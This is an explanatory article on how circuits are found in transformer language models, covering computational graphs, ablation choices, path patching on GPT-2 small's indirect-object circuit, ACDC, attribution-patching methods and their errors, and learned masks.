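# How circuits are found in neural networks, and how the results depend on the sparsity of the graph

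## What is a circuit, and which graph is it part of?

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds the products, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats these steps on the results many times to produce an answer. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to recover those rules by examining the network's internals. Researchers in this field usually explain networks in terms of circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour on one narrow task, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

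Researchers define a "part" precisely by drawing the calculation as a computational graph. Each node is a unit that computes a value, each edge means that one node's value enters another node's calculation, and a circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that leads from the input to the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) adds that the circuit should be minimal and faithful. A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task when the edges outside the circuit carry values from a different input. This definition leaves open what a node is, so the researcher decides before the search begins, and the decision has a large effect on how small the circuit looks.

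The idea began with image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that the basic units of a network are features, which are directions in its activations (the intermediate values of the calculation) that stand for something recognisable. Weights connect features into circuits, often of fewer than a dozen features. One of their main examples was a family of neurons that respond to curves. They worked out a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights, then set weights by hand to the same design and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended this work to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, starting with toy versions of at most two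 layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) then traced the circuit that GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the procedure in three steps (choose a task, choose a graph, prune the graph by experiment) and automated the last. The meaning of "circuit" changed in the move from images to text. In most language-model work, the nodes are large components of the network rather than features, and the edges are more abstract connections rather than actual weights.

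### How a transformer becomes a graph

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each layer has twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) of 3,072 neurons. Each component takes its input from the stream through a fixed matrix of weights, computes a result, and adds it back to the stream. Researchers call taking the input "reading" and adding the result "writing". After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

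Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at earlier positions, and turns the matches into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by a matrix, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

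Because components only ever add to the stream, its content at any depth is an exact sum of identifiable contributions. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁),

where y₀ is the embedded input. Each term inside the bracket becomes an edge into node i. No single weight in the model corresponds to such an edge. Elhage and colleagues speak of "virtual weights": the matrix with which one layer writes, multiplied by the matrix with which a later layer reads, however many layers lie between them.

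*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges when whole heads and whole MLP layers are used as nodes. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) count 28,512 edges from head to head, 3,744 between a head and either an MLP or the input, 78 among the MLPs and the input, and 157 into the output. (Their formula also gives 158 nodes, made up of 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output, although they write 156 in the text.) Most edges run from head to head because each head receives every earlier component's output three times, for its query, key and value.

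This graph is dense by construction. Its 158 nodes form 12,403 pairs, and every pair has at least one edge except the 792 pairs of heads in the same layer, which run in parallel. A GPT-2 small with random weights would have the same 32,491 edges. An edge in the head-level graph means that one component could affect another, and finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

### What it means to remove an edge

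The experiment is ablation, which replaces a term in the sum with another value. Omitting the term is the same as setting it to zero (zero ablation), a value that later components may never have received in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs. Other methods use the component's value on another input, either a random one (resample ablation) or a partner that differs only in the detail that matters for the task, as "The key on the cabinet" differs from "The keys on the cabinet". Hanna and colleagues use such partners. If z is the value on the current input and z′ the value on the partner, each edge delivers m·z + (1 − m)·z′, where m is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest.

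A toy network shows what difference the choice makes. It has six nodes: the input E, two heads A and B in the first layer, an MLP C, a later head D, and the output O. Every node feeds every later one, but A and B are in the same layer and have no edge between them, so there are 14 edges. Let n be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Head A outputs n. Head B outputs 3 on every sentence. C doubles A's output. D outputs d, a number between −1 and 1 that encodes the topic of the sentence. The output node computes C + B − 3 + 0.01·D and predicts "are" if the result is positive and "is" if it is negative. The other edges exist but have zero weight.

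One path, E→A→C→O, does the task. If we keep those three edges on "The keys on the cabinet" and give the other eleven edges their values from the singular sentence, the score is 2 + 0.01d, exactly as in the full network. Using average values instead gives nearly the same score. Using zeros removes B's constant 3, so the score falls to −1 and the circuit predicts "is". A researcher who ablates with zeros will therefore count B→O as a fourth edge, while one who uses partner sentences will leave it out. Both choices are defensible, because the network does depend on that 3, but B carries no information about the subject.

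In real models, the methods give very different results. Li and Janson distinguish between ablations deleting information the model needed and inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To isolate the damage from deletion as far as possible, they replace a component's value with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. For B in the toy network, that constant is 3, and B's importance drops to zero. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as values from random other inputs, and 33.0% as much as means. They interpret this to mean that the older methods mostly measure spoofing. Partner sentences come closest to the optimal constant, but they require inputs that match token for token, which is easy when swapping names but hard when studying something like the effect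 of adding "not" to a sentence.

### One model, many graphs

If we merge A and B in the toy network into a single "attention layer" node, the graph has five nodes and ten edges. The circuit still has three edges, so its share of the edges rises from 21% to 30%, even though the network's calculation hasn't changed.

Researchers who study real models call this kind of choice granularity. Conmy et al. and Bhaskar et al. split each head into four nodes, for query, key, value and output. Li and Janson object that the edges inside a head are then placeholders, because cutting one has the same effect as ablating the whole head. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) changes the graph more, by giving every component a separate node at every token position. On the name-completion task, the graph of GPT-2 small then grows to about 593,000 edges, depending on the length of the prompt. The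 graph of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, grows to about 25.7 million. A hundred edges make up 0.3% of GPT-2 small's ordinary head-level graph and less than 0.02% of the position-level one. The finer graph may need more edges for the same job, but a percentage is still hard to interpret without knowing which graph it refers to.

The graph is finer still when each MLP neuron is a node. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, counts about 630 million candidate connections in GPT-2 small at this level, some 19,000 times the head-level number. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes at several levels at once, which shows how much a circuit shrinks at finer levels. On a pronoun task in GPT-2-XL, a larger version of the model with 48 layers, 19 attention layers (40%) keep at least one head. But in the layers that contain most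 of the surviving heads, only one to six of the 25 heads per layer remain, so the circuit includes a far smaller share of the heads than of the layers.

Finer units are not always better, because even a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could see nothing that all three had in common. If a neuron with five such meanings feeds another with five, the one edge between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately. The suspected cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting the representations overlap. Overlap would be useful in a transformer because far more neurons write into the residual stream than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway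 up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by a hundred to one.

If the hypothesis is right, neither heads nor neurons are natural nodes. Researchers can instead learn the nodes, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's activations as a few active features out of a large set. A graph of learned features has no fixed size, since the researcher chooses how many features to train. It also only approximates the model, and Wang gives this reconstruction error as a reason for staying with heads and neurons.

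### Four things called sparse

The literature uses "sparse" for at least four properties, and a network can have one of them without the others.

"Sparse" most commonly describes a small circuit. Conmy and colleagues' automatic search kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small for the task of completing a year range ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"). A small fraction of a large model's edges can still be a large number. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits with 0.04% of the 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, which leaves around 1,500 edges to explain. There are other measures of size besides edge count, and Li and Janson note that earlier work gives little guidance on whether a few nodes with thick connections are easier to understand than many nodes with thin ones.

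Weight sparsity is a property of the model and does not depend on the task. Researchers call ordinary models such as GPT-2 small dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. Some researchers have trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, so two neurons can have no connection where a dense model would have a weak one.

Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input. A model with no zero weights can still have it, and different units may be active on another input.

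Finally, a model may have connections everywhere but only a few strong influences between units. Wang looks for these using only the weights. A coefficient between 0 and 1 measures how closely the directions one component writes line up with the directions another reads. Of the 28,512 head-to-head edges in GPT-2 small, 1,051 stand out from edges of the same kind that span the same number of layers. Of some 623 million neuron-to-neuron pairs, 2,066 reach a coefficient of 0.5, while random directions would give none. These numbers depend heavily on the baseline. When the baseline is randomly oriented heads, 47% of the head-to-head connections are significantly stronger than chance, and the graph no longer looks sparse. Strong alignment in the weights also shows only what a connection could carry, though Wang's check on ordinary text is mildly reassuring. The activations of strongly aligned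 neuron pairs have a median correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs.

The 68-edge circuit therefore comes from a model with dense weights and a dense graph, and several things could contribute to its small size. GPT-2 small may use very little machinery to complete a year range. Each node is a whole head or MLP layer, which may contain a great deal of machinery that the graph does not show. The search, with its particular ablation and cut-off, may also have removed edges that another search would keep. The circuit's size does not establish its accuracy either, because a circuit can give the right answers by a route that the full model does not take.

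## How do patching and its gradient approximations choose the edges of a circuit?

Researchers traced the first detailed circuits in language models by hand, and later automatic searches copy much of their method. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The missing name is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A person could solve it by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out the repeated name, and writing down the one that is left.

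### The circuit for indirect objects

To find the parts of the model that do this, the team measured the logit difference and took values from a second prompt. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token, and the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of that size means the model rates the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The second prompt had the same grammar but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing marks either Alice or Bob as the answer.

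Activation patching takes one head's output on the second prompt and inserts it into a run on the first. If the logit difference falls, the head matters. But every later component reacts to the change, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the head works through. The team therefore developed path patching, which measures the influence of one head (the sender) on one chosen receiver, such as the final output or another head's query. It has five steps:

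1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Prepare a new run on the original prompt. Fix every head's output at its stored value from that prompt, except the sender's, which gets its value from the second prompt.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLPs recalculate.
4. Save the value that the receiver would compute in this run.
5. Run the original prompt once more with the saved value inserted at the receiver, and let everything after it respond.

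The average fall in the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts measures the importance of the path. Because the other heads stay fixed in step 3, the sender can affect the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

The team began at the output and worked backwards. Patching the direct path from each head to the output produced large falls for three heads and large rises for two. All five attend mostly to "Mary" from the last word of the prompt. To check that the first three copy whatever name they attend to, the team multiplied the vectors for many names by these heads' weights. The name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. To find what makes these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the team patched paths into their queries and identified four more heads. Patching paths into the values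 of those four identified another group, and the team continued this way back to the first layer.

The search ended with 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both numbered from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
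| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' queries away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Look back from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Look back from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are ablated |

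The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name "John" and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, the team patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both were wrong. Let p be 1 if the position is right and −1 if it points to "Mary", and let t be 1, 0 or −1 if the name is right, random or swapped. The logit difference was close to 2.31p + 0.99t, so the position affects it more than twice as much as the name does. With both reversed, the logit difference favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

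Surprisingly, when the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The team kept the eight backup heads with the largest effects as a group and concedes that the cut-off was arbitrary. Backup heads are a problem for every method that tests one part at a time, because a part will look unimportant if another can replace it.

With all other heads ablated, the 26 retain 87% of the logit difference. The account is still incomplete. It treats the MLPs as background, although the model fails at the task if all of them after the first layer are ablated. It did lead to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then repeating "Mary" should confuse it, and adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the rate at which it preferred "John" from 0.7% to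 23%. A control sentence that repeated "John" instead did no harm. (The team admits that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.)

### ACDC: one experiment per edge

Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search with an algorithm they named ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It needs prompts for the task, a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold τ. It doesn't need a right answer, because it compares whole predictions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the full model gives token i probability pᵢ and the pruned graph gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). The algorithm works as follows:

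1. Start with the full graph and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the current node, choose one incoming edge and give it its value from the corrupted prompt. Edges that the search has already removed keep their corrupted values too.
3. Compute the divergence from the full model. If it has risen by less than τ since the last accepted graph, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
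4. After trying all the node's incoming edges, go on to the next node.

The search therefore needs one run of the model per edge, or about 32,000 for GPT-2 small. A search on IOI took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor, using a coarser graph that doesn't separate queries, keys and values. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges in larger graphs sometimes took hours.

The size of the circuit depends on τ. Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to a four-layer model on the task of naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation. With τ at 0.005, the search kept 258 of 1,377 edges, and the divergence from the full model was 0.33. With τ at 0.095, it kept 34 edges, and the divergence was 1.2. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but small increases can add up over hundreds of removals.

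The 34-edge circuit closely matched a 37-edge circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. The mean logit difference was −1.7 for the 34-edge circuit and −1.6 for the hand-made one, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average both circuits scored a wrong argument above the right one. Two methods can identify similar edges as the most important and still leave out too much for the circuit to do the task.

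On IOI, ACDC found a circuit with nine heads at a threshold of 0.0575. All nine were among the 26 in the table, but the negative name movers were missing. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, the circuit gained the negative name movers, but it then had 443 edges and included heads that the manual work had never mentioned. When ACDC optimised the logit difference instead of the divergence, it missed the negative heads at every threshold. Removing a head that lowers the right answer's score improves that metric, so ACDC removes it.

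The order of the tests can also affect what ACDC keeps. Suppose two heads both supply the missing name and either is enough. ACDC tests the first and removes it, because the second still supplies the name. It then tests the second and keeps it, because without it neither head would supply the name. In the opposite order, it would keep the first. Conmy and colleagues always went from later layers to earlier ones and saw the order change a result in one of their experiments. The backup name movers are an example of this kind of redundancy in a real model.

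To score ACDC, they used circuits from earlier manual studies as the reference and measured how well the search separated edges inside them from edges outside. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and guessing would give 0.5. ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on the task of completing a year range. With each task's own metric in place of the divergence, the scores were 0.59 and 0.46. They then tested two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were certain. ACDC recovered both perfectly when it ablated with zeros, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 with values from corrupted inputs, which had been the right ablation for real language models. The reference circuits for the language models are less certain than those for the compiled programs. The IOI reference has 1,041 edges because it joins every head in one group to every head in the next,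 whether or not anyone had tested the connection.

### A gradient for every edge

ACDC repeats nearly the same calculation thousands of times. Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching in 2023. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses it to score edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

Take an edge from node u to node v. On the clean prompt u outputs the vector z, and on the corrupted prompt it outputs z′. Patching the edge adds z′ − z to the input of v. If the change is small, its effect on a metric L is roughly the change multiplied by the slope of L at that point. For vectors, the slope is a gradient, with one number per coordinate of v's input, and the product is a sum over the coordinates:

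score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of v).

Running the model once on each prompt gives z and z′ for every node. A single backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, gives ∂L/∂(input of v) for every v. After these two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, scoring each edge only requires multiplying two vectors. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

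In the toy network from the discussion of ablation, patching A→C on the plural sentence changes C's input from 1 to −1. C doubles its input, so the score has slope 2 with respect to that input, and EAP predicts a change of −2 × 2 = −4. Actually patching the edge also changes the score by −4, from 2 + 0.01d to −2 + 0.01d. The estimate is exact because the toy network is linear.

EAP and ACDC were compared on three tasks whose circuits had been found by hand. EAP recovered the reference edges better on two of them, and ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third. Syed and colleagues say that the number of runs ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This is an overstatement, because ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows roughly as the square of the number of nodes. EAP still needs far fewer runs, since it takes three passes for a graph of any size.

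When Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with real patching on the Python task, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice the size of those effects. EAP still beat a method based on real patching, perhaps partly because choosing edges requires only a rough ordering of them. The manual circuits are also imperfect, so small differences in how well two methods match them are hard to interpret. Syed and colleagues got their best results on the Python task by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remained.

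### When the slope is flat

The gradient describes how the metric changes only near the clean value, while patching can move the value far away. Suppose an edge carries a single number z, and the metric depends on it as f(z) = min(z, 1), which rises until z reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let z be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching changes the metric by f(0) − f(3) = −1. But the slope at z = 3 is zero, so EAP's score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and EAP ranks the edge last. If we swap the prompts, so that z is 0 on the clean one and 3 on the corrupted one, patching changes the metric by 1. The slope at the clean value is now 1, so EAP's score is 3, three times the true effect.

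The KL divergence is zero when the pruned graph and the full model agree, and it can't be negative. The unpatched model is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero for every edge, so EAP can't use this measure, which Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC.

To fix this, Hanna and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method from research on which input words matter to a model. It averages the slope along the path between the two values. In the first example, the slope is 1 on the third of the path between 0 and 1, and zero on the rest. The average is 1/3, and (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, the true effect. The method is always exact for a single number, because the average slope times the distance is the total change. In practice, a computer samples the path at a few points. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only one has slope 1, and the estimate is −0.6. This understates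 the effect, but it is no longer zero, so the edge can be detected.

Their method, EAP-IG, doesn't follow a separate path for each edge, which would be slow. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at every node:

score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v) at blend k.

Five steps were enough in their tests, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. But it loses the guarantee, because changing the embeddings changes every activation at once, so the gradient at v no longer shows the effect of changing only the one edge.

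They then compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured how much of the model's performance each circuit retained, rather than its overlap with manual circuits, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is the model's performance on the corrupted prompts. The largest differences were on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits retained nothing until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had selected many heads with no incoming edges in the circuit, and it scored the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. Once disconnected parts were removed, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. EAP-IG avoided this failure, and it also outperformed EAP by at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country and by about 0.1 on year ranges.

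The gradient methods did not always match real patching. On IOI, circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6. On a task of naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), EAP-IG with the KL divergence did better than real patching and found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about that result, because a circuit can reach a high score by omitting parts that work against the right answer. Real patching is also a flawed standard, since it tests each edge with all the others intact and does not measure how edges work in combination.

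EAP-IG's scores correlated with those of real patching at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But over the complete list of edges, EAP's ranking agreed better with that of real patching. EAP-IG's advantage came mainly from the top 50 edges, which give a circuit most of its performance.

### Changing the backward pass

AtP*, which János Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, targets two specific failures of the gradient instead of averaging it over a path. The first occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A slightly different query would change almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a completely different query could redirect the head. AtP* therefore recomputes the attention proportions with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the calculation after that. The second failure occurs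 when a component raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. The two effects can nearly cancel, and a small error in estimating either one then outweighs their sum. AtP* repeats the backward pass with different layers blocked, so that the effects don't cancel in every pass.

RelP (relevance patching) uses a single backward pass, as EAP does, but changes how that pass computes gradients. The model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before a component reads it, and RelP treats the scaling factor as a constant. It also treats attention proportions as constants, so a head becomes a fixed mixture of values. It rewrites an MLP's nonlinear function as the input multiplied by a gate, and freezes the gate at its current value. Where two varying quantities multiply, RelP halves the gradient to each, because an ordinary gradient would count the product twice. For y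 = ab, the slope times the value is ab for a and ab again for b, which makes 2ab in total.

If we treat min(z, 1) in the same way, its value at z = 3 is 3 multiplied by a gate of 1/3. Freezing the gate gives a slope of 1/3, so the estimated effect of patching in 0 is −1. This is correct, but only because the corrupted value is 0. If it were 0.5, the true effect would be −0.5, while the frozen gate would give about −0.83. RelP replaces the local slope with the slope of a straight line through the origin, which often estimates the effect of a large change better but is still an approximation.

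*RelP* (2025) compares both kinds of score with real patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. RelP's scores were closer to the patching results, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This fits RelP's rules, which freeze the attention pattern, so no gradient flows back to the query and key that produced it. A head that works by changing another head's query, as the S-inhibition heads do, should therefore get little credit.

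### Measuring the error

The most detailed account of why attribution scores go wrong is by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that patching makes to it, and M the metric. Then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Attribution patching keeps only g·δ. For example, if M is a² and patching moves a from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient term gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the second term, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, supplies the rest.

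The correction can be computed without building the full matrix H, which can be very large. A second backward pass, applied to g·δ, gives the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. The dot product of this vector with δ gives the number needed for the correction.

Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mostly from the response of the rest of the network, rather than from the nonlinear function inside the patched neuron, where the curvature is easy to calculate. The curvature of the whole downstream calculation was between 2 and 66 times as large as that of the neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. They argue that this is why AtP* and GIM, another modified gradient method, can remove only part of the error.

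The correction can overshoot if δ is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K equal steps and correct each one, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K². The table gives their average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects. "Factual" refers to the recall of simple facts.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
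|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On factual recall, even five steps leave an error of about half the range. Zhang and Wang write that a single step reduces the error on attention heads by 72–90%, but none of the 14 model–task pairs in their full table falls in that range. The error fell by 4–62% in twelve cases and by 92% in one, and it more than doubled in the remaining case, Pythia-410M on IOI. The five-step version did better. In smaller models, it matched or beat integrated gradients computed separately for each head, using the same amount of computation. For models with eight billion weights or more, Zhang and Wang estimate that the separate integrated gradients would take about 25 days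 of processor time per task.

The method assumes a smooth metric. This matters in the earlier example, where min(z, 1) has no slope or curvature at z = 3, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Five steps give −0.6, the same as averaging the gradient at five points.

Researchers can correct only the estimates that seem unreliable. To find them, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate, and treat a high ratio as a sign of unreliability. A zero estimate counts as infinitely unreliable, so this check would at least catch the min(z, 1) edge. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. However, the check is fairly imprecise. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36%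 of the flagged components had an error that large.

These errors can leave a high-ranking head out of a circuit. Head 4.11 is one of the two previous-token heads in the IOI table (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head). Real patching ranked it seventh among GPT-2 small's heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would exclude it. The correction moved it up to twelfth.

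These scores are for heads and neurons rather than edges, and better scores for individual parts don't guarantee a better circuit. GIM, for example, was designed to find faithful circuits, but in Zhang and Wang's comparison its scores for single heads were worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

### From scores to a circuit

In a dense model, almost every edge has some effect and a nonzero score, so researchers still have to decide how many edges to keep and which ones. Taking the edges with the highest absolute scores keeps parts like the negative name movers, while taking those with the highest positive scores leaves these parts out but gives a circuit that performs better. Either rule may choose edges that don't connect to each other, as EAP did on subject–verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search, which makes the locally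 best choice at each step, than from taking the highest-scoring edges.

Much of the recent improvement has come from this stage. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three changes on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a common set of tasks and models for comparing search methods. They recomputed the scores on random resamples of the prompts to find edges whose scores were consistent, set a ratio that gives priority to edges with strong positive scores, and replaced greedy selection with integer linear programming, which chooses the whole set of edges at once under fixed constraints. They report that the resulting circuits were more faithful than those of earlier methods on several of the benchmark's tasks and models, though not all.

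ACDC and plain EAP are now used mainly as baselines. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists EAP-IG and the newer EAP-GP as improvements in scoring, and PEAP as an extension that gives separate scores to edges between different token positions. It also describes other methods that treat the choice of edges as an optimisation problem and directly learn an on-off switch for each edge. The ranking of all these methods can depend on the test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, notes that a different choice of ablation can reverse it.

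Most researchers combine the two approaches. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, they often rank the edges by an attribution score that takes little compute, then confirm the top candidates by actual patching or ablation. The second step removes edges whose scores were too high, but it can't recover an important edge whose score was mistakenly near zero, because that edge is never tested.

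## How do learned masks choose a circuit?

Scoring edges one at a time misses how they work in combination, even if every score is exact. Researchers can instead learn a mask by giving every node or edge a switch and adjusting all the switches together until a small set of nodes or edges does the task.

Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, and either is enough. The loss (the measure of how badly the circuit performs) is 0 if at least one is on and 1 if both are off. Removing either one alone leaves the loss at 0, so both get an importance score of zero, and a circuit made of the highest-scoring edges leaves out both and fails. Now suppose that edge C raises the right answer's score by 2 and edge D lowers it by 2. Removing either one alone changes the result, so both look important. ACDC would test removing C and put it back, then do the same with D. But removing both leaves the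 result unchanged, so a smaller circuit could omit them.

A mask handles both cases by treating the choice as a single optimisation problem. If mᵢ is 1 when part i is on and 0 when it is off, the aim is to minimise

L(m) + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ),

where L is the loss with all the switched-off parts ablated, and λ is the price of keeping a part. L can be the error on the task or the divergence from the full model. With λ at 0.3, keeping both A and B costs 0.6, keeping neither costs 1, and keeping one costs 0.3, so the best mask keeps one. For C and D, the best mask keeps neither. Trying every mask is impossible for a real model, since the number of subsets of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges has 9,781 digits.

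### Switches without a gradient

Training a network relies on gradients, and an on-off switch doesn't have a useful one. If a switch turns on when a parameter passes zero, a small change to the parameter usually leaves the switch's value unchanged, and at zero the value jumps. The number of parts switched on has the same problem.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, solved this for a different purpose, which was to make networks smaller and faster. They made each switch random and trained the distribution it comes from. For a switch with trained parameter θ, they do the following:

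1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + θ)/β), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β is a fixed constant.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

This is called the hard concrete distribution. With θ at 0 and β at 0.5, about 23% of draws are exactly 0, another 23% are exactly 1, and the rest are in between. The draws in between change smoothly with θ, which gives the loss a gradient. The probability that a switch is not zero, here 77%, is also a smooth function of θ, so the sum of these probabilities can replace the count of parts in the objective.

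The other common solution keeps the switches at exactly 0 or 1 when the model runs, but computes gradients as if each switch changed smoothly between 0 and 1. Louizos and colleagues object that these "surrogate gradients" are biased, because they are the gradients of a function that the model didn't compute.

Both solutions use the derivative of the loss L with respect to a switch m. If an edge into node v delivers m·z + (1 − m)·z′, this derivative is (z − z′) · ∂L/∂(input of v), which is the EAP score with the opposite sign. EAP computes it once, with every edge on, while mask training recomputes it at every step for the current circuit.

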